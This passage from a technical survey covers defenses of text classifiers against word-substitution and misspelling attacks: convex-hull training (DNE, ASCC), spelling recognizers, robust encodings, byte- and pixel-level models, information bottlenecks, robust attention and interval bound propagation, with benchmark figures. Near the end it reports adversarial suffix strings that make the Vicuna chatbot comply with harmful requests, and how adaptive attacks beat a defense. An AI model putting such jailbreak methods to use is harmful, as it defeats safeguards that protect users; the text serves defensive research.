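Training on shifted vectors gave the best clean accuracy in the table and the worst robustness. Both versions were easier to attack, on average, than a classifier with no adversarial training, though the effect varied widely between attacks. Shifting vectors to raise the loss increased TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 94.7% but reduced A2T's from 59.5% to 43.0%. On a second, shorter set of film reviews, the average success rate was 60.5%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary training.

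These results don't settle whether the whole approach works, because the shifts were tiny. Altinisik and colleagues limited their norm to 0.003, whereas Zhu and colleagues used limits between 0.15 and 0.6 on eight GLUE tasks. Training on shifts of at most 0.003 does little to prepare a model for a change of word. Li and colleagues later found that removing the limit from FreeLB made it much more robust to word substitution.

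### Keeping the shift among the synonyms

A larger limit creates a different problem. Because a ball around a word's vector extends equally in every direction, one large enough to reach all the synonyms also contains a lot of unrelated space. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) partly addressed this by steering the shifts toward the vectors of existing words, but kept the ball as the limit. Region-based training replaces the ball with a region built from the synonyms.

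The region is the convex hull of the synonyms' vectors, which contains every weighted average of them. If a word *u* has *T* allowed replacements, including itself, with vectors *v*₁, …, *v*_T, its hull is

conv *S*(*u*) = { *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_T*v*_T : every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1 }

Suppose "film", "movie" and "picture" have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their convex hull is the triangle with those corners. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (0.3, 0.2) inside it, while a weight of 1 on "movie" and 0 on the others gives the vector for "movie". Nearly every point other than the corners is a mixture rather than the vector of a real word.

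Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, projected word vectors onto two dimensions and compared the hull of a word and its synonyms with the smallest ball and the smallest box that contained them. On average, the hull had 8.4% of the ball's area and 29.2% of the box's. The difference is far greater in the full space, which has hundreds of dimensions, because the hull of a word and eight synonyms has at most eight.

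#### Random mixtures: DNE

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues trained on random points in the hull. Their method, DNE, draws each word's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that sum to 1. One setting controls how even the weights are. It can range from putting nearly all the weight on a single word, which imitates a real substitution, to keeping every sample close to the average of all the synonyms. DNE then takes gradient steps on the weights to raise the loss, and trains on the points it passes through.

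DNE also enlarges the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms, because the finished classifier blends words again at test time and averages its predictions over several random mixtures. Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "decent". The classifier will then mix "decent" with synonyms of "decent", perhaps including "adequate", which may not be on the list for "good". Training only on the hull of "good" might not cover such a mixture.

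On IMDB, an LSTM with ordinary training scored 89.8% on clean text but misclassified every review attacked with a genetic algorithm. With DNE, it scored 88.2% on clean text and 77.2% under the same attack. Replacing words with random synonyms, in training and at test time, gave 8.1% under attack. DNE also worked on BERT, although less well. On SNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 19.9% to 61.6%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point.

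Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The full version had 75.4% accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB. Most of the robustness came from the enlarged hull, which sets the region that training covers, and the gradient steps, which search that region for bad cases. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the enlarged hull and to 40.8% without the gradient steps. It fell less, to 66.0%, when a single mixture replaced the average at test time, and to 62.6% when training adjusted only the original word's embedding rather than those of all the words in the mixture.

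#### Mixtures pushed toward real words: ASCC

Dong and colleagues used the same kind of hull in a method called Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), but dropped the random sampling and searched for the worst mixture directly. The shifted vector for the word at position *i* is

*v̂*(*x*ᵢ) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · *v*(*S*(*x*ᵢ)ⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*ŵ*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*ŵ*ᵢₖ)

The second formula is a softmax, so the weights are always positive and sum to 1. The program can therefore take any gradient step on *ŵ* without leaving the hull, so it needs no projection.

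A search of this kind tends to settle on a blend that is not close to any word. To discourage that, ASCC subtracts a penalty based on the entropy of the weights, *H*(*w*ᵢ) = −Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ log *w*ᵢⱼ. The entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight, and about 1.1 when three words share it equally. For a text of *n* words, the attack looks for

max over *ŵ* of [ *L*(*v̂*(*x*), *y*) − *λ* · (1/*n*) Σᵢ *H*(*w*ᵢ) ]

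where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For training, Dong and colleagues replaced the loss on the shifted text with two terms: the ordinary loss on the original text, and *β* times the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the original and shifted versions. The training objective is

min_θ E[ max over *ŵ* of ( −log *p*(*y* | *v*(*x*)) − *λ* · (1/*n*) Σᵢ *H*(*w*ᵢ) + *β* · KL[ *p*(· | *v*(*x*)) ‖ *p*(· | *v̂*(*x*)) ] ) ]

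They set *λ* to 10 and *β* to 4. Training adjusts the word vectors along with the rest of the network.

The table shows results, in percent, for an LSTM on IMDB. PWWS is a greedy attack that replaces words in an order based on their importance and on how much each replacement lowers the correct label's probability.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
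| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Shifts within a ball around each word | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box around the synonyms, as used for proofs | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Real substitutions chosen by gradient, as in HotFlip | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

Dong and colleagues tried ball radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result, which was far behind every method that used the synonym lists. The effect of the entropy penalty is more direct evidence that closeness to real words matters. For a CNN on the same reviews, accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with it, and clean accuracy rose from 80.6% to 82.2%.

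Much of the protection seems to come from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from an LSTM trained with ASCC, froze them, and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. The new model kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for one built on standard vectors. A CNN built on the same ASCC vectors kept 71.9%. A likely explanation is that ASCC moves synonyms' vectors closer together, so swapping one synonym for another changes the input less.

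ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but it lowered clean accuracy on IMDB from 92.2% to 77.5%, nearly tripling the error rate on ordinary reviews. A spam filter with these accuracies would probably be unacceptable unless attacks were very common.

### When robustness carries over to text

The reply to the doubt about unreal vectors is that a region can contain the real substitutions as well as the unreal points. If it does, the highest loss anywhere in the region is at least as high as the highest loss on any permitted text:

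max over real substitutions of *L* ≤ max over the region of *L*

A model with low loss throughout the region would then also have low loss on every real substitution. Zhu and colleagues similarly call an attacker who shifts embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because shifting embeddings can also produce changes that no text could.

That claim depends on the size of the region. If replacing a word moves its vector by 1, a limit of 0.6 on the norm of the total shift excludes even a single replacement. The limit applies to the whole text, and ten such replacements produce a total shift of √10, or about 3.2. Small vector shifts and text edits each allow changes that the other does not.

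The hull avoids this difficulty because each word has its own hull, and each of the word's synonyms is a corner of it, however far away the synonym lies. But the hull is guaranteed to cover only words on the defender's list. In the experiments by Zhou, Dong and their colleagues, the attacker and the defender used the same synonym sets. Li and colleagues tested BERT on AG News with different sets for each. They built the attacker's lists from vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart and the defender's from ordinary vectors.

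| Method | TextFooler, shared lists | TextFooler, separate lists | TextBugger, shared lists | TextBugger, separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

These are accuracies under attack, and TextBugger can also misspell words. With separate lists, both methods still beat ordinary BERT, which scored 19.1% under TextFooler. But under TextFooler, each lost more than half the advantage it had with shared lists. A defender who doesn't know which synonyms an attacker will use should expect results closer to the lower figures.

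Even with complete coverage, training on shifted vectors would not guarantee robustness, because it only approximates the worst case, as training on substituted words does. ASCC takes ten gradient steps per batch, and a search that short can miss a corner of the hull where the model fails. BERT also splits rarer words into pieces. A synonym with more pieces than the original word takes up more positions in the input, so no shift of the original vectors can reproduce it.

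The same limitation is more serious for inserted text. An added sentence adds new vectors and leaves the old ones in place, so it lies outside every region described here. In tests on models that rank or grade texts, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that PGD training did not reliably help against injected content. Reward models, which grade the answers of other language models, were sometimes less robust to inserted sentences when PGD training was stronger.

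## Experiments that change the input stage, the layers or the attention

The other main way to build a complete defense is to redesign the network. A redesign can change the stage before the embeddings, so that different spellings of a word reach the network as the same input, or it can change the features or the attention deeper in the network. Some architectures have proofs of robustness, but most of the evidence for the designs below comes from running attack programs against them.

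Tests of a redesigned classifier are informative only if the attacker can adapt to the new design. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) uses the standard definition of an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defense and optimizes the attack against it. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that non-adaptive attacks give only a baseline.

In *SEPP*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021) describe a system that compares the outputs of five classifiers and overrules one that disagrees suspiciously with the rest. On IMDB reviews altered to fool a CNN, it raised accuracy from 22.9% to 94.0%. But the attack targeted only the CNN. An attacker facing the whole system would search for texts that fool the combination, and the 94.0% doesn't measure how hard those are to find.

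### Recognizing words before classifying them

Misspellings are unusually damaging to text classifiers because they break words into unfamiliar tokens. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that many character edits push a sentence's embedding outside the region around the original, while most word-level edits stay inside it. Training on small vector shifts is therefore a poor defense against typos, and several researchers have tried to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier.

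Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word-recognition network in front of the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter occurs in between. A bidirectional LSTM processes these representations for the whole sentence and predicts the intended words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Because the representation leaves out the order of the inner letters, "beuatiful" and "beautiful" give the recognizer the same input.

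The recognizer also needs a rule for words it cannot identify. Pruthi and colleagues tried passing the word on unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and consulting a background recognizer with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. They tested each version on short film reviews. The attacker could add, drop, swap or replace inner letters in words of at least four letters, but could not change common function words.

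| Rule for unknown words | Words recognized wrongly | Clean accuracy of BERT | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognizer | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background recognizer | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training helped far less, with accuracy reaching only 47.0% after one edit. The most accurate recognizer did not protect the classifier best. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with what they call sensitivity, the number of different inputs the classifier receives divided by the number of misspellings the attacker tries. When unknown words passed through unchanged, 100 misspellings gave BERT about 30 different inputs. Replacing unknown words with "a" reduced this to about 11, which left the attacker fewer chances to find one that BERT misclassified.

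However, using the neutral word lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% on 200 examples from MRPC, the paraphrase task, partly because the recognizer replaced correctly spelled names.

The attack tried every permitted single edit, so an attacker limited to one edit would gain nothing from knowing about the recognizer. For two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and then searched for a second, so it could have missed more damaging pairs. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the attacker make one edit in every word. They trained a recognizer with the neutral-word rule for each of six GLUE tasks. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 35.3% under attack, even though the attack tried only a few misspellings of each word.

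### Giving many spellings the same code

Jones and colleagues' own defense does not try to recover the intended word. It gives each word a code that the word shares with many of its misspellings and often with other words. If *α* is the function that encodes a text and *g* is a classifier trained on encoded texts, the prediction is

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*α*(*x*))

A good encoding has to be stable, meaning that misspellings rarely change the code. It also has to let the classifier distinguish texts with different labels, which Jones and colleagues call fidelity. These aims conflict. "Aet" is one edit away from both "at" and "abet", and "abeut" is one edit away from both "abet" and "about", so an encoding that no single edit could change would have to give "at", "abet" and "about" the same code.

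- If all three words share a code, no single typo can change it, but the classifier cannot distinguish "at" from "about".
- If each word has its own code, the classifier can distinguish them, but "aet" must get the code of either "at" or "abet". Whichever it gets, an attacker can use the typo to change the other word's code.
- If "at" and "abet" share a code and "about" has its own, only the rare word "abet" is exposed, since "abeut" takes the code of the more common "about".

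Jones and colleagues turned this compromise into a score for any grouping of words into clusters:

*Φ* = *γ* · Fid + (1 − *γ*) · Stab

Stab = −Σ *ρ*(*w*) · |*B*(*w*)|

Fid = −Σ *ρ*(*w*) · ‖*v*_w − *μ*_w‖²

Here *ρ*(*w*) is the frequency of word *w*, and |*B*(*w*)| is the number of codes its misspellings can map to. The vector *v*_w has a 1 in the position for *w* and 0 elsewhere, and *μ*_w is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's cluster. Adding a rare word to a common word's cluster barely changes the average, so it reduces fidelity much less than merging two common words does. The program starts with 100,000 words in separate clusters and repeatedly makes the merger that raises *Φ* most, until none raises it.

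Grouping spellings also makes an exact test possible, because a program can cover every misspelled version of a sentence by running the classifier on each possible encoding. With one edit allowed per word and the first and last letters fixed, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions, and an SST-2 sentence has 10⁹⁷ on average. But 66% of the SST-2 test sentences have only one possible encoding. The table gives averages over the six GLUE tasks.

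| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one edit per word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random misspellings too | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| Word recognizer and BERT | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Most stable codes and BERT | 72.7% | 70.0%, exact |
| Balanced codes and BERT | 76.1% | 71.3%, exact |

The exact figures are robust accuracies in the strict sense, so an adaptive attacker limited to the permitted edits cannot lower them. The guarantee does not cover other edits, such as changing a word's first letter or making two edits in one word. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to synonym swaps but consider inserted sentences harder to handle.

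Clean accuracy fell by ten points on average, but results varied widely between tasks. The balanced codes had 80.7% robust accuracy on SST-2 but only 49.8% on RTE, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has two labels, so a program that always gave the more common one would score at least 50% under any attack.

Developers still use simpler repairs. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish with fixed rules that undo look-alike letters, repeated characters, extra spaces and digits used as letters. The rules reduced the share of predictions changed by six attacks from 8.7% to 3.0%. The developers had applied the alterations themselves, so this test shows that the rules work on known tricks but not how well they would work against someone looking for a new one.

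### Reading characters, bytes or pixels

A model that reads single characters has no multi-letter tokens to break. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares CANINE, a character-level transformer, with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT after the same training on sentence similarity. At a character noise rate of 0.1, CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance, while the others kept 49% to 55%. Under word-level noise, all four kept 85% to 90%, which suggests that CANINE's advantage comes from how it splits text.

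Models that read bytes, the units computers use to store characters, can keep their advantage on noisy text even after training on it. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. Researchers fine-tuned the original and the byte-level version on altered questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion. When the test text had spaces between its characters, the original scored 46.59 even after ten passes through the training data, while the byte-level model improved from 48.78 to 56.07. The original also lost almost two points on clean text, while the byte-level model stayed at about the original's starting level. The drawback of byte-level models is longer inputs. *TokSuite* (2025) found that ByT5, another byte-level model, was robust to altered text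 in several languages but split words into more pieces than any other model in the comparison.

Pixel-based models read an image of the text, in which a Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a". *MIXAR* (2026) tested such models on predicting a missing word and answering simple questions. With look-alike letters at a rate of 0.1, they kept 54% to 83% of their clean accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for models that use a tokenizer. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each word as a separate image and uses an easier test, assuming that misspellings do not change how the text splits into tokens.

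A model that resists noise at a fixed rate may still fail when an attacker searches for the worst edit. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, one chosen edit cut a character-level LSTM's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, while a word-level LSTM fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-level network treats nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word, whereas the character-level network receives a different input for each one, which gives the attacker more to choose from. The whole-word model suffered most in the smishing experiment by Chiuseni and colleagues, but the two results need not conflict, because that attack made many edits and could turn most of the informative words into unknown ones.

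### An information bottleneck after BERT

Repairing spelling doesn't stop attacks that use correctly spelled synonyms. A change deeper in the network might help against both misspellings and synonyms. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, placed a narrow layer between BERT's output and the final classifier. They suspected that BERT's output includes features that predict the label well on ordinary text but are easy for an attacker to change. A layer that has to discard most of its input may drop these features and keep the ones most closely tied to the label.

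Let *X* be the text, *Y* the label and *T* the features that leave the layer. Training aims to minimize

−*I*(*Y*; *T*) + *β* · *I*(*X*; *T*)

The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero when they are independent. The first term rewards features that reveal the label, while the second, weighted by *β*, penalizes features that reveal anything about the text.

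Neither term is practical to compute directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced the first with the ordinary classification loss. For the second, the layer turns each text into a probability distribution over features, *P*(*T*|*X*), instead of a single vector. The mutual information is the average KL divergence between this distribution and *P*(*T*), the distribution over all texts together. Since *P*(*T*) is unknown, they substituted a normal distribution *Q*(*T*). The substitution can only raise the average, because

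E[ KL( *P*(*T*|*X*) ‖ *Q*(*T*) ) ] = *I*(*X*; *T*) + KL( *P*(*T*) ‖ *Q*(*T*) )

and the last term is never negative. Lowering the left side therefore lowers an upper limit on the mutual information. The final training loss is

*L* = *L*_classification + *β* · KL( *P*(*T*|*X*) ‖ *Q*(*T*) )

If a text's distribution equals *Q*, it carries no information about the text. Any departure from *Q* adds to the loss, so it lowers the total only if it improves the classification enough. Zhang and colleagues set *β* to 0.1 and passed on 100 numbers per text for SST-2 and AG News and 200 for IMDB, instead of BERT-base's 768.

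The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, in percent. The attack could change at most 15% of the words.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2 / 25.3 | 94.5 / 9.1 | 91.5 / 0.8 |
| BERT with FreeLB | 93.9 / 29.5 | 94.7 / 13.6 | 92.5 / 38.3 |
| BERT with bottleneck | 93.3 / 37.6 | 94.2 / 68.6 | 91.5 / 52.2 |
| BERT with both | 94.1 / 40.4 | 94.4 / 70.8 | 92.4 / 64.3 |

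The bottleneck barely reduced clean accuracy and worked well with FreeLB, which trains on shifted embeddings. The bottleneck also raised IMDB accuracy from 24.3% to 64.3% under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words by editing characters. The gain on SST-2 was smaller. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit on changed words there, accuracy under TextFooler dropped to 21.1%, compared with 5.6% for plain BERT. The IMDB attacks used only 200 reviews, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 3.5 points.

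Other experiments give the explanation some support. On SST-2, robustness rose with *β* and then fell, as expected if a very narrow bottleneck also discards useful features. Placing the bottleneck after later BERT layers improved accuracy both with and without an attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that a word's meaning depends on its context, which the network has not yet taken into account at the embedding layer.

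This is their main objection to InfoBERT, an earlier method that applies a bottleneck to the word embeddings. They say InfoBERT also uses each word's gradient to select local features, then trains the model to increase the mutual information between those features and the model's representation of the whole text.

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object to the amount of computation needed to approximate mutual information. They found that the features of clean texts occupy a few dimensions that overlap little with the changes attacks cause. They add a layer that projects BERT's features onto a few learned dimensions and back, and train it to preserve as much of the original features as possible. An extra loss term discourages any statistical link between what the layer keeps and what it discards.

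In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attack programs queried the redesigned models directly, so they could adjust their searches to those models' probabilities. This makes the test much stronger than SEPP's. TextFooler submitted an average of 2,078 texts per IMDB review to the bottleneck model, up from 611 for BERT. However, all four attacks were general-purpose. An attacker with the model's parameters might do better by looking for the substitutions that most change the compressed features.

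### Attention that discounts outlying tokens

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, changed the averaging step inside attention and kept all the trained parameters. Ordinary attention computes a token's new vector *z* from the vectors *v*ⱼ of all the tokens, with weights *a*ⱼ that sum to 1:

*z* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

This average is also the point *z* that minimizes Σⱼ *a*ⱼ‖*v*ⱼ − *z*‖², the weighted sum of squared distances. Because the distances are squared, a vector ten times as far away contributes a hundred times as much to the sum, so an altered word whose vector is an outlier can pull the average a long way.

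Hou and colleagues replaced the square with a penalty that grows more slowly. The version that worked best for BERT, the minimax concave penalty (MCP), is *r* − *r*²/(2*γ*) for a distance *r* below *γ*, and constant beyond that. The new attention step works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary weighted average *z*.
2. Measure the distance from *z* to each token's vector.
3. Give each token an extra weight *w*ⱼ = max(1/‖*v*ⱼ − *z*‖ − 1/*γ*, 0).
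4. Compute a new average, *z* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually for three rounds in total.

Suppose three tokens have equal attention weights and the one-number "vectors" 0, 1 and 8. Their ordinary average is 3. With *γ* = 4, their distances of 3, 2 and 5 from that average give extra weights of 0.083, 0.25 and 0. The outlier, 8, no longer counts, and the new average is 0.75. A second round changes it only to about 0.78. Hou and colleagues prove that no round increases the total penalty, although the rounds may not reach the lowest possible penalty. On AG News, three rounds raised BERT's average running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

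The table shows their results on AG News, again as clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary attention | MCP attention |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 / 19.7 | 93.2 / 39.2 |
| RoBERTa | 93.4 / 13.0 | 93.7 / 24.4 |
| DistilBERT | 93.5 / 13.2 | 93.9 / 29.3 |
| ALBERT | 93.0 / 20.6 | 93.8 / 48.9 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 94.1 / 42.1 | 94.0 / 56.8 |

On AG News, BERT without any retraining did about as well as BERT trained with FreeLB, which reached 38.0% in the same experiments. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.8% to 22.1%, again without retraining. Hou and colleagues let TextFooler change any share of the words, so these numbers do not show that the bottleneck is the better defense. Even FreeLB's result on AG News differs greatly between the two papers, at 13.6% and 38.0%.

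One table in the paper makes the RTE results look better than they are by pairing DistilBERT figures from different values of *γ*. It lists a clean accuracy of 63.3% and an accuracy of 28.2% under TextFooler, up from 7.9%. In the more detailed results, the setting with 28.2% under attack had a clean accuracy of only 56.0%, and the one with 63.3% on clean text had 9.4% under attack.

Hou and colleagues also tested larger models on SST-2, but in these tests the attacker altered only the instruction that accompanies each review. With twelve altered words, a T5 model with 770 million parameters scored 29.7% with ordinary attention and 61.4% with MCP. With five altered words, the scores were almost the same, at 63.4% and 64.4%. On LLaMA, with seven billion parameters, MCP reduced clean accuracy too much. Penalties that still square short distances worked better, and Hou and colleagues report an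 improvement of 17.8%. Neither experiment shows how the new attention would handle altered reviews in models of this size.

As with the bottleneck, the attacks on the BERT-size models queried the redesigned network but were not built to exploit it. The paper's clearest evidence on adaptation comes from a different task, in which an attacker adds a string of characters to a harmful request to make Vicuna, a chatbot derived from LLaMA, comply. The paper tested one setting of the new attention, and it helped much less against an attacker who could adapt. Strings found by attacking the original Vicuna worked 91.8% of the time on that model and 21.8% of the time on the redesigned one. When the attacker searched against the redesigned model directly, the success rate was 78.6%, compared with 87.4% for the original.

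## Proofs by tracking intervals through the network

A proof of robustness has to cover every text in the perturbation set, which usually contains far too many to check one at a time. Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers them all at once by computing, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the network can take for any permitted version of the text. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case the final ranges allow, no permitted alteration can change the prediction.

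Researchers first used IBP on image classifiers. Two groups adapted it to text in 2019. Jia and colleagues worked on synonym swaps, while *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, covered both synonyms and typos.

### From a box of word vectors to a range of scores

Jia and colleagues start with the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its permitted replacements. If *φ*(*w*)ⱼ is coordinate *j* of the vector for word *w*, the box at position *i* runs from

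ℓᵢⱼ = min *φ*(*w*)ⱼ to *u*ᵢⱼ = max *φ*(*w*)ⱼ, over all *w* in *S*(*x*, *i*)

Suppose a one-word review has the vector (1, 0), and the word has two synonyms with the vectors (0.8, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.2). Across the three words, the first coordinate lies between 0.8 and 1, and the second between −0.2 and 0.4. A classifier multiplies the coordinates by the weights 1 and −1, adds the results to get a score, and labels the review positive if the score is above zero. The true scores of the three words are 1, 0.4 and 1.1.

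IBP computes the range of scores from the box alone. The lowest score combines the smallest first coordinate with the largest second coordinate, because the second weight is negative, and equals 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The highest is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Since the lowest score is above zero, the label must stay positive whichever word the attacker chooses.

The interval is loose because its upper end is 1.2, while no word scores more than 1.1. The 1.2 comes from the corner (1, −0.2), which takes one coordinate from the original word and the other from a synonym. The looseness is harmless here, but in other cases it can push the lower end below zero and make the proof fail.

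A real network has many layers, and each kind of layer needs a rule for turning input intervals into output intervals:

- **Linear layers.** Write each input interval as a midpoint and a half-width. The output's midpoint is the weighted sum of the midpoints (plus any constant), and its half-width is the sum of the half-widths multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the midpoints 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.8, the half-widths 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.4, and the interval is again 0.4 to 1.2.
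- **ReLU.** This function replaces negative numbers with zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so the rule applies it to both ends. An interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2.
- **Products.** The extremes of a product always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the rule computes all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest. Multiplying −1 to 2 by 3 to 4 gives −4 to 8.
- **Softmax.** A label or word gets its highest probability when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum. With one score between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 1, the first probability lies between 50% and about 88%.

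The rules for linear layers and ReLU came from the work on images. Jia and colleagues added rules for products and softmax, which LSTMs and attention need. The amount of computation no longer depends on the number of possible texts. For a ten-word sentence with eight synonyms per word, the program looks up 90 vectors to build the boxes and then makes one pass through the network, instead of classifying 3.5 billion sentences.

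### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

An ordinarily trained network has such wide intervals that the proof almost never works. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to make them narrower. The final range of scores gives an upper limit *u* on the loss that any permitted alteration can cause, and training minimizes the sum over all training texts of

(1 − *κ*) · *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + *κ* · *u*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)

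where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the limit. Unlike the loss on a text that an attack has found, *u* can never be lower than the true worst case, so making it small enough guarantees the right label.

In the example, a common loss function for two labels, log(1 + *e*^(−score)), gives 0.31 for the original word and 0.51 at the lower end of the interval. With *κ* = 0.8, the value Jia and colleagues used for IMDB, the training loss is 0.2 × 0.31 + 0.8 × 0.51, or about 0.47.

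Training on full-sized boxes from the start is difficult, so the program starts with boxes of zero size and widens them gradually. It multiplies each side's distance from the original vector by a factor *ε* that rises from 0 to 1. Halfway through, the box in the example runs from 0.9 to 1 in one dimension and from −0.1 to 0.2 in the other, and the scores range from 0.7 to 1.1. The program also raises *κ* from zero over the same period. On held-out IMDB reviews, training with full-sized boxes throughout lowered the CNN's certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% and the bag-of-words model's from 68.8% to 46.6%. The bag-of-words model reached 66.3% when *κ* also started at its final value, so the schedule matters less for that model than the first comparison suggests.

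The arrangement of the word vectors had a larger effect. Jia and colleagues passed fixed, pre-trained vectors through a small trainable layer before drawing the boxes, so that training could move the vectors to make each box fit its group of synonyms closely. Without this layer, they could not get a CNN above 52.2% certified accuracy.

### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

The main experiment compared three kinds of training on IMDB. Random augmentation added four random rewrites of each review. For 1,000 test reviews, the table gives accuracy under a genetic attack and then certified accuracy, both in percent.

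| Training | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6 / 0.8 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.0 |
| Random augmentation | 34.6 / 3.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 33.0 / 0.0 |
| IBP | 70.5 / 68.9 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

With IBP training, certified accuracy and accuracy under the genetic attack are within two points of each other for every model, so the true robust accuracy is known to within two points. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long with IBP training as with ordinary training.

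IBP training lowered the CNN's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 89% to 81%. The IBP-trained CNN scored only 86% even on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutions may add too much noise, or that better optimization or tighter bounds might close the gap. Some substitutions in their sample attacks do look harmful, such as replacing "worst" with "toughest", "bad" with "wicked" and "badly written" with "desperately written". A model that has to ignore such changes probably loses some evidence about the reviewer's opinion.

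A simpler way to get a guarantee would be to give all linked synonyms the same vector, much as Jones and colleagues gave many misspellings the same code. Jia and colleagues found that chains of synonyms would then put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". IBP avoids this because each box contains only the direct replacements for one word.

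After IBP training, the genetic attack succeeded mostly on reviews that the CNN had originally classified with low confidence. Of the reviews that the CNN classified correctly before the attack but not after, only 14% had originally received more than 70% probability for the correct label, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN. IBP training also nearly eliminated errors that took many substitutions to produce, so when the attack succeeded, it had nearly always changed only a couple of words.

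On SNLI, the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair. A bag-of-words model's accuracy under attack was 40.5% with ordinary training, 68.5% with random augmentation and 75.0% with IBP. Its certified accuracies were 2.3%, 7.7% and 72.7%, respectively. IBP lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 79%. A model that uses attention to compare the sentences gave similar results, with 73.7% under attack and 72.4% certified after IBP training. Random augmentation came much closer to IBP in accuracy under attack here than on IMDB, probably because a short sentence has far fewer versions than a long review.

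### What exhaustive checking found

Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who can make only a few edits, up to a limit *δ*. Giving every word or character its own box allows all of them to change at once, which is more than this attacker can do. They replaced the boxes at the input with a simplex, the convex hull of the original text's vectors and one point for each possible single edit. Each edit's point lies in the same direction from the original as the edited text, but *δ* times as far away.

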